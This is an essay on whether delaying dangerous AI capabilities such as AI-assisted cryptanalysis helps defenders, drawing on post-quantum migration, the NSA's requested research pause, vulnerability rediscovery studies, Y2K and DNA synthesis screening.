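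If the attack is on RSA or elliptic curves, harm falls as the migrated share rises. However, AI that gets better at cryptanalysis might break the replacement instead, and then a later attack does more harm. Suppose that in the toy case an attack hits the old algorithm with probability *p* and otherwise hits the new one, with a spare standard ready. If *m* is the migrated share, each year of a short delay reduces expected harm by *p*(1 − *m*) units and increases it by (1 − *p*)*m*. The net reduction is *p* − *m*, so delay helps only while the chance that the attack hits the old algorithm is greater than the migrated share.

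Website signatures have barely begun to migrate, so they meet this condition easily. Even if choosing another standard took three years, *p* would only have to exceed about 0.23. For browser encryption, where about three-quarters of connections use the new algorithm, *p* would have to exceed about 0.75. Hybrid encryption lowers that figure, because an attacker who breaks only the new half still cannot read the traffic. For the weaknesses disclosed in December, *p* is 1 because they do not affect the new standards, but nobody knows *p* for future research.

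Postponing the attack may be impossible. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they can work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when small teams can develop the technology cheaply and many parties want it. Mathematics can be done with pen and paper, which makes it extremely hard to ban. US controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code crossed borders easily.

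A delay only has to last until owners have migrated, though, so it doesn't matter much that someone will eventually succeed. AI cryptanalysis is also easier to control than pen-and-paper work while it depends on models that only a few companies have. Many groups could afford the computing used in the attack on HAWK, but the attack also needed a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. This control weakens as comparable models spread and the adaptation buffer runs out.

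A pause in research postpones discovery by defenders, but the harm depends on when attackers get the capability. Stopping work at a friendly laboratory delays attackers only if that work would have reached them through theft, publication or a commercial product. Limiting what a commercial model will do for its users delays attackers more directly.

Whether owners slacken probably depends on what they know. A secret delay keeps from them news that might have made them hurry. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the December warning prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to stronger encryption. But an agency can request a pause and still warn the public, as the NSA did. Fixed deadlines also help. Owners without one are more likely to slacken than a federal agency that must finish by 2030 and has to keep working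 even when there is no news.

A migration cannot be sound if all cryptanalysis is paused. Candidate schemes "exist to be attacked before they are deployed, not after", according to a comment on HAWK in Live Science's *AI found a weakness*. Rainbow and SIKE might have become standards if nobody had attacked them. The value of looking for flaws in ordinary software is more disputed, and *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* uses data to examine it.

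A narrower pause could cover only algorithms already in use and leave researchers free to attack candidates. The two are hard to separate, because a method that breaks a lattice-based candidate may also work against ML-KEM, which most browsers already use. Secrecy can also do lasting harm. Sandberg cites evidence that the secrecy orders the US government places on some patents appear to have kept inventions out of the public domain, but also reduced later invention, even after the government lifted them.

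### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The last premise, that no rival reaches the capability first, is partly an empirical question. Rediscovery occurs when someone independently finds a weakness that someone else already knows about. In 2017, two groups measured how often this happens in software, during a debate over whether the US government should keep flaws secret for spying or report them.

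For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart got rare access to the records of a private group that looks for flaws and writes exploits. They checked which of the more than 200 flaws in the records, dating from 2002 to 2016, had become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public.

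These figures support secrecy, but others in the same report support it less. About a quarter of exploits last no more than a year and a half after the flaw's discovery. If rediscovery accounts for all of those losses, newly found flaws are rediscovered at a rate of about 17 percent a year, three times the rate for the stockpile as a whole. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit is 22 days, so a rival who rediscovers a flaw can use it soon afterwards.

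Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often more than one party found the same flaw in widely used software. Their first version reported that people rediscovered 15 to 20 percent of flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes.

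*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) gives lower figures. These slides, from a conference panel where both groups presented, show 268 duplicates among 2,649 flaws, or 10.1 percent. The rate was 2.4 percent for OpenSSL, 6.2 percent for Chrome, 17.1 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. The revised paper, published in October, gave 12.7 percent overall and 10.8 percent for Chrome.

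The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a secret flaw becomes public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often several people find the same flaw in a popular product, where many of them are probably looking in the same places. The rate from Herr and colleagues also cannot be projected year by year, since more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure, perhaps because developers then fixed the flaw and left nothing to find.

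Neither study measured how often a hostile agency finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, which is what critics of secrecy most want to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is this common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or apply stricter scrutiny to their reasons for keeping them. Ablon's slides, by contrast, suggest that a low rate might favour secrecy, because flaws may be so plentiful that disclosing one protects hardly anyone, or so hard to find that others are unlikely to come across them. The slides add that even a small chance of rediscovery may still be too risky.

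If RAND's rate applied to a weakness in public-key cryptography, outsiders would have about a 21 percent chance of finding and disclosing it by the end of 2030. That would be a fairly good argument for delay, but the rate comes from people searching through software before AI could do much of the searching. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses, possibly the same ones, within the same few months, and two companies' models produced different attacks on HAWK within weeks of each other. Models with similar abilities, trained on the same published mathematics, are likely to make similar discoveries at similar times.

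The rival that matters most is one that would keep its findings secret. Geo News reports estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That gap is not a forecast of when a rival would find a weakness, because someone still has to set a capable model to work on the problem. Even so, it would be unwise to plan on a monopoly lasting until 2030.

### The NSA's request to pause

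NSA officials evidently thought some delay was possible. According to reports that Cornelißen summarises, the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to interrupt their cryptography research even before the December warning. Further work was to be done only by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the concern behind the request. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. If they are right, a laboratory that continues its research may save an attacker much of the work.

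Anthropic and OpenAI replied indirectly in their statement of December 5, which announced no pause. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and that early findings give defenders time to act. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods.

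The companies cited Goldwasser, who supports caution in disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to assess a weakness and protect their systems. But Goldwasser thinks slowing down discovery itself is a mistake, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The distinction is useful because delaying publication gives owners time while still keeping defenders informed. But it doesn't address the concern about theft, because a thief can take an unpublished result. The companies' promise of tighter security addresses that concern better, though outsiders cannot check it.

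Reports conflict on whether the work stopped. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, but two anonymous sources told Reuters the same day that all three had. According to Geo News, Google's cryptography research had practically stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. OpenAI referred reporters to the joint statement, and the other two companies did not respond. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had reported Google's pause before.

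These accounts may be compatible. A company could stop developing new attacks but keep testing models before release and writing up older results. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, in the middle of its reported pause.

The NSA is also considering longer-lasting restrictions. Geo News reports that proposed rules would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. It is unclear whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. They would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s. According to CIRSD, a think tank, the NSA had earlier tried to prevent the publication of cryptographic research after academics developed public-key methods in the 1970s.

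OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how such sensitive work happens and who sees the results. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. The controls would first hurt people who obey the rules. The government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it.

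The proposed first look raises a separate problem, because the NSA breaks codes and also protects American systems. It could warn owners about a finding or keep it for spying, the same choice the rediscovery studies were meant to inform. In December it chose to warn owners, and did so sooner than the companies had expected.

### Research or a pause: an example

The toy case can show when research is worth the risk of theft. Suppose attackers working alone would find the weakness in year 6 of the ten-year migration. If defenders pause their research, nobody gets a warning, and exposure is 0.8 units.

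If defenders continue the research, they find the weakness in year 4 and warn owners, but with probability *q* the method leaks to attackers at once. Suppose the warning doubles the pace of migration, so the remaining 60 percent of the system finishes in year 7. If the method doesn't leak, attackers arrive in year 6, when only 20 percent of the system is unmigrated, and exposure is 0.1. If it leaks, exposure is 0.9. Expected exposure is therefore 0.1 + 0.8*q*. This is lower than the exposure from a pause as long as *q* is below 0.875, so defenders should continue even if a leak is more likely than not.

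If owners ignore the warning, exposure is 0.8 without a leak and 1.8 with one. The expected exposure from research is then 0.8 + *q*, and the pause is better if there is any chance of a leak.

Real owners fall in between. Some react to a warning and others do nothing, as Rescorla found with web servers. The results below assume that a fraction of owners double their pace and the rest carry on as before.

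| Owners who double their pace | Expected cost of research | Research is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 + 0.80*q* | 0.875 |
| Half | 0.45 + 0.90*q* | 0.39 |
| A third | 0.57 + 0.93*q* | 0.25 |
| None | 0.80 + *q* | Never |

The case for research is much stronger if attackers are close behind defenders. If attackers would find the weakness three months after defenders do, a pause leads to a loss of 1.65 units. Research leads to a loss of at most 1.62 units if a fifth of owners respond, even if a leak is certain. If no owner responds, a pause reduces the loss by at most 0.15 units, because attackers would have had the method almost as soon anyway.

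A warning can also help attackers by revealing that there is something to find. Suppose it brings their own discovery forward from year 6 to year 5. If all owners double their pace, research is still better for any *q* below 0.8. If only half do, research is slightly worse than a pause (0.825 units against 0.8) even if nothing leaks. A vague warning is therefore risky when few owners can act on it.

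In reality, the companies already had findings to report when the pause began, so the government could have both a warning and a pause. More research would still help owners, because the NSA still allows the elliptic curve P-384 and long RSA keys, and an owner relying on either as a stopgap would want to know whether it has the same weakness. But a more complete attack is also more useful to a thief. Letting a small, isolated team continue is a sensible compromise, provided its conclusions reach the owners who need them. Nobody has published an estimate of *q*, so the public cannot tell whether stopping everyone else did more good than harm.

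### Ways to hasten the migration

Faster migration protects owners from attackers who ignore a pause. It needs no secrecy, and a system that has migrated stays that way. But it is difficult because it involves millions of owners, rather than the handful of companies involved in a pause.

Governments have mostly relied on deadlines. In June the White House gave US federal agencies 120 days to submit migration plans and set a phased schedule. Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mainly on inventories and planning, then run pilots and migrate the first priority systems by 2028. The 2030 deadline for encryption and the 2031 deadline for signatures apply only to their most important systems, and the rest have until 2035.

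Putting encryption first suits a threat from quantum computers, but if someone turns the December findings into a practical attack on signatures, 2031 may be too late. Agencies need not support TLS 1.3, which post-quantum web encryption requires, until January 2, 2030. An agency that waits until then has less than a year to switch on the new encryption.

The retirement of SHA-1 showed that deadlines work best when missing them has consequences, so browser makers may be able to do more than the White House to hasten the migration to post-quantum signatures.

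Purchasing rules put the burden on suppliers. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists the 2027 rule for national security systems. The White House also wants civilian agencies to require post-quantum cryptography in the types of product for which it is available. A supplier that has to build it for the government has little reason to leave it out of products for other customers. However, these rules work only as fast as buyers replace their equipment.

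Defaults work faster because they reach people who never read security advisories. A browser update can switch millions of users to the new encryption overnight, most without noticing. Intermediaries can do the same for servers. Cornelißen notes that website owners whose servers cannot handle post-quantum connections to Cloudflare can route traffic through its tunnel software instead. But a default usually adds the new method without removing the old one, so somebody still has to switch off the fallback.

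Subsidies make the most sense for owners who would bear only part of the damage from an attack, such as a small water utility. They can also make later migrations cheaper. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, so early buyers lowered the cost for later ones. Cryptography may offer similar savings, since many owners can use the same tested library or key-storage chip once someone has paid to develop it. Subsidizing these shared parts would probably achieve more than dividing the same money among individual owners. The US is also funding practical experience through a pilot migration, which the Department of Commerce must complete by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

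AI could do some of the migration work. Owners have to find old cryptography before they can replace it, and the White House recommends automated tools that scan source code, lists of software components and network traffic. An AI model could go further by rewriting the code that calls RSA and testing the result. Experience with software flaws suggests that this would help most where one company owns the code and can approve changes quickly, and would help less with code maintained by volunteers, who already receive more AI-generated reports than they can handle. A model can't replace a chip soldered into a router, but it might help the owner find out which routers have one.

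### The risks of haste

Hurried work contains more mistakes, and a mistake in a new system can be easier to exploit than the weakness the system was meant to remove. OpenSSL's first fix in 2002, for example, let outsiders crash the server. Even cautious measures add complexity. The White House calls hybrid encryption "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh its drawbacks before adopting it.

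Haste can also commit owners to a bad replacement. In the toy case, finishing two years early saves 0.69 units if an attack on the old algorithm arrives in year 5. A break of the new algorithm in year 10 causes a loss of 5 units, even with a spare ready. If finishing early leaves less time to examine the new algorithm, it is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of such a break by about 14 percentage points. If the attack on the old algorithm is itself only 50 percent likely, the limit is 7 points. This is a reason to hurry installation rather than the selection of standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have already been through years of public scrutiny, so installing them faster leaves only slightly less time to examine them.

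A rushed owner may also start with the easiest systems. Suppose again that a tenth of the systems account for half of the possible harm. If owners leave those critical systems until last but finish the whole migration in eight years, an attack in year 5 causes 1.47 units of harm, even though adoption is higher every year than in a ten-year migration. Taking the full ten years would have limited the harm to 1.25 units if owners migrated systems in no particular order, and to 0.69 if they started with the critical ones.

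## Whether the lesson holds outside cryptography

Owners who are replacing RSA have several advantages, and the timing argument depends on all of them:

- A replacement exists, and cryptographers have spent years trying to break it. Owners can use any extra time to install it rather than invent it.
- The work has a recognisable end. Once owners have removed the old algorithm everywhere, an attack on it can harm only secrets that someone has already recorded.
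- Outsiders can measure progress, as Rescorla did by sending test messages to web servers.
- Vendors can update many systems remotely, so a large share can change within a year.
- The replacement removes the particular weakness. A flaw in RSA is useless against a system that no longer accepts RSA.

Some of these advantages are missing even in cryptography, for instance where a chip cannot accept updates. Other fields lack more of them.

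### The Year 2000 repair

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. From January 1, 2000, such a program could read 00 as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates or interest wrong. Owners knew the date in advance and could not move it, so Y2K tests only the part of the timing argument that concerns installation.

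*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes both permanent and temporary repairs. Replacing a system or expanding all its years to four digits was permanent but expensive. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two-digit years but made the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the failure, in this example to 2020. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), most fixes outside the US were temporary because owners had simply set their clocks back. So although Y2K had a clear deadline, many owners met it without finishing the work.

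John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, estimated that fixes cost $100 billion in the United States and another $100 billion elsewhere, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* gives other worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

The money prevented some serious failures. Thomas reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have worked, and that a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators set the clocks forward as a test. Even so, fifteen reactors shut down, credit card systems rejected valid cards, and a faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Owners corrected many of these problems quickly.

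One of the worst failures went unnoticed for much longer. In January 2000, a laboratory system used by nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

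### Did less-prepared countries suffer more?

In September 1999, a Senate panel was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. If harm depended mainly on the share of systems repaired, these countries should have suffered most, but there was little disruption anywhere. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concludes that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted, and argues that owners of all but a few critical systems should have waited for something to fail and then fixed it.

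Italy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out that the £1.6 million its government is said to have spent covers only the running costs of a coordinating body. Thomas cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for all Italian Y2K spending in 1999. That is $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the US and $38 in Venezuela.

Countries that started late also got more repair work for their money. In 1996, forecasters expected repair costs to rise from $1 or $2 per line of code to over $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but automated tools cut them to a few cents. Relative to its size, Italy may therefore have done much more than half as much repair work as the US.

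Some countries also hid their failures. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, attributed this to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Small businesses are better evidence for Quiggin's view. Many of the 23 million in the US were not ready, yet few reported trouble in January. The government's Y2K council said that companies seldom report problems they fix quickly. It cited surveys in which over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K failures, almost none of them publicly known. Quiggin notes that this implies fixing systems after they failed had worked.

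Forecasts of the damage were also far too high. In early 1999, the expected failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, was 2 to 3 percent. The Senate committee reports that by the end of the year, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

However, Quiggin goes too far in arguing that people could have predicted the outcome by mid-1999. Consultants had expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, and no critical system had failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, seeing no failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three in 1999, which would imply five or six in 2000. Both men were also defending earlier positions. Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, and Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K business.

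Y2K shows that the share of systems already migrated matters little if an unrepaired system does little damage or its owner can fix it in an afternoon. Most date errors were obvious, and nobody was searching for computers that still had them. A forged signature looks genuine and the forger chooses the victim, so a broken signature algorithm is more like the failure at the hospital laboratory than a jammed ticket machine.

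### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer supplies. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If AI gives malicious people knowledge they lack, screening may still keep them from getting the DNA.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the US market. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. NIST will test the screening systems and maintain the list of sequences. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy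 takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, reports other reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the US and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls it real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

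A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Certificate authorities had just as little reason to give up SHA-1 until browser makers set a rule for all of them. Congress could set such a rule for US suppliers by passing the Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) or a similar House bill. The office of Senator Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the Senate bill, lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among its supporters. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

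*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets 2030 goals for the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen and 90 percent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Whether meeting these goals would count as an "after" depends on what an attacker knows. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random fails 72 percent of the time. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of them, just as a forger needs only one old root key that browsers still trust.

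Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This makes progress harder to measure publicly. Cloudflare can publish its encryption figures without helping an eavesdropper much, but a public list of suppliers that do not screen would help attackers.

Screening also hinders attackers without removing the underlying weakness, which is that people can catch the disease. Someone has to keep updating the list, testing the systems and checking customers. Monrad and colleagues report that technical advances in the past six months have required changes to their strategy, and they concede that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped. Most suppliers may eventually screen, but they will have to keep doing so indefinitely.

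With screening, delaying a dangerous capability keeps some value indefinitely, because coverage never becomes complete. Suppose that coverage rises evenly from zero to 80 percent in four years and then stays there, and that harm is proportional to the uncovered share. If a year without screening causes 1 unit of harm, a one-year delay prevents 0.9 units at the start and 0.2 units from year 4 onwards, even in year 50. In a cipher migration, delay stops reducing harm once the migration is complete. Anyone who proposes waiting until society is ready should therefore say what level of screening coverage would be enough.

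A long delay may not be possible anyway. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting AI models can gain a few months at most, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones. A three-month delay would save 0.05 units once coverage had reached 80 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer investing in defences such as better order screening, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

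### Which defences can society finish?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort such defences. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to secret files. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep false documents among the real ones so that a thief learns less (remedy).

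The table applies their categories to several measures, including two from cryptography and biology, and separates work that ends from ongoing work.

| Measure | Type | What can be finished | What needs upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Avoidance | Getting suppliers to join | The list of sequences, customer checks and tests |
| Replacing RSA | Defence | Removing the old algorithm | Watching for attacks on the new one |
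| Training staff to recognise fake emails | Defence | Very little | Retraining as staff and emails change |
| Backup power for hospitals | Remedy | Installing the generators | Fuel, tests and eventual replacement |
| Rerunning a manipulated election | Remedy | Passing a law that allows it | Investigating suspicious elections |

A measure's upkeep depends less on its type than on whether attackers can adapt to it. Training employees to recognise phishing emails needs updating because criminals can respond by writing better ones, whereas a generator works equally well whatever caused the power cut.

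Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to be a continuous cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures whether it worked and starts again. They call the capacity to do this "resilience". Where a defence needs constant upkeep, a delay has lasting value mainly if people use it to build that capacity, for instance by funding a team at NIST to test screening systems. A later budget cut could undo the gain, whereas a browser that has dropped RSA stays safe from attacks on RSA without further spending.

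Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own, so restrictions are tempting even where they would achieve less.

### When the dangerous capability also builds the defence

Code-breaking AI cannot install new encryption in a hospital, but a more general AI might both create a danger and help to remove it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considers a superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It would be dangerous in itself but could also speed up other research. Bostrom compares it with advanced nanotechnology, which could build objects atom by atom and which someone might use to make tiny machines that copy themselves and destroy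 the biosphere.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come first because it would make progress in nanotechnology much faster. That would shorten "the period of vulnerability" between the development of dangerous replicators and the deployment of adequate defences. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

The period of vulnerability lasts until the defence has been both invented and installed. Suppose that each step takes ten years without superintelligence, and that someone has a 10 percent chance of releasing a replicator in each year before the defence is in place everywhere. The chance of disaster is then 88 percent. If superintelligence cuts invention to six months but installation still takes ten years, the chance is 67 percent. If installation also falls to two years, it is 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but in this example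 about two thirds of the improvement comes from faster installation.

Bostrom was aware of the distinction. In the same paper, he says defences should ideally be *deployed* before many independent powers have the offensive capability. But it is unclear how much a superintelligence would speed up deployment. If one country could release a protective system for the whole planet, millions of owners would not have to act, although other governments might object. But if every government had to approve the defence or every hospital had to buy it, even a brilliant design would not prevent delays. Project Glasswing is a modest warning of such delays, since Anthropic's models found software flaws much faster than volunteers could patch them.

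The nanotechnology example is also an argument about order, not speed. Bostrom wants superintelligence early because it could reduce many risks. But if dangerous nanotechnology is decades away, superintelligence could be delayed by ten years and still come first. People could use those years to prepare for the dangers of superintelligence. The example counts against such a delay only if the delay might let nanotechnology arrive first.

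### When evidence from ciphers should change a decision

A company may have to decide whether to hold back an AI model that could help someone misuse biology. Evidence from ciphers supports waiting only if a protection that works against this misuse is already spreading and will spread noticeably further before a rival releases a similar model. If nobody has invented the protection, the company is relying on research to produce one in time, and past migrations are little help in estimating how long the research will take.

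The protection must also reduce harm as its use spreads. Screening does this if attackers cannot tell which suppliers to avoid, but it helps much less if they can. Someone must also maintain the protection after the delay ends. Finally, the harm must be serious and hard to repair. Most Y2K failures did not meet this condition, but a pandemic would.

The company should also ask whether the model would help to build defences. If it would speed up vaccine research, withholding it from everyone would delay defences in a way that withholding a code-breaking tool might not. Giving vetted laboratories early access, as Anthropic did for software defenders, would avoid part of that delay.

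The US screening policy is due to take full effect by October 2027, but it binds only buyers with federal funding. Waiting until then would do little to stop an attacker with private money unless suppliers had begun to screen every customer. If Congress required all US suppliers to screen from a fixed date, the case for waiting until that date would be much stronger.
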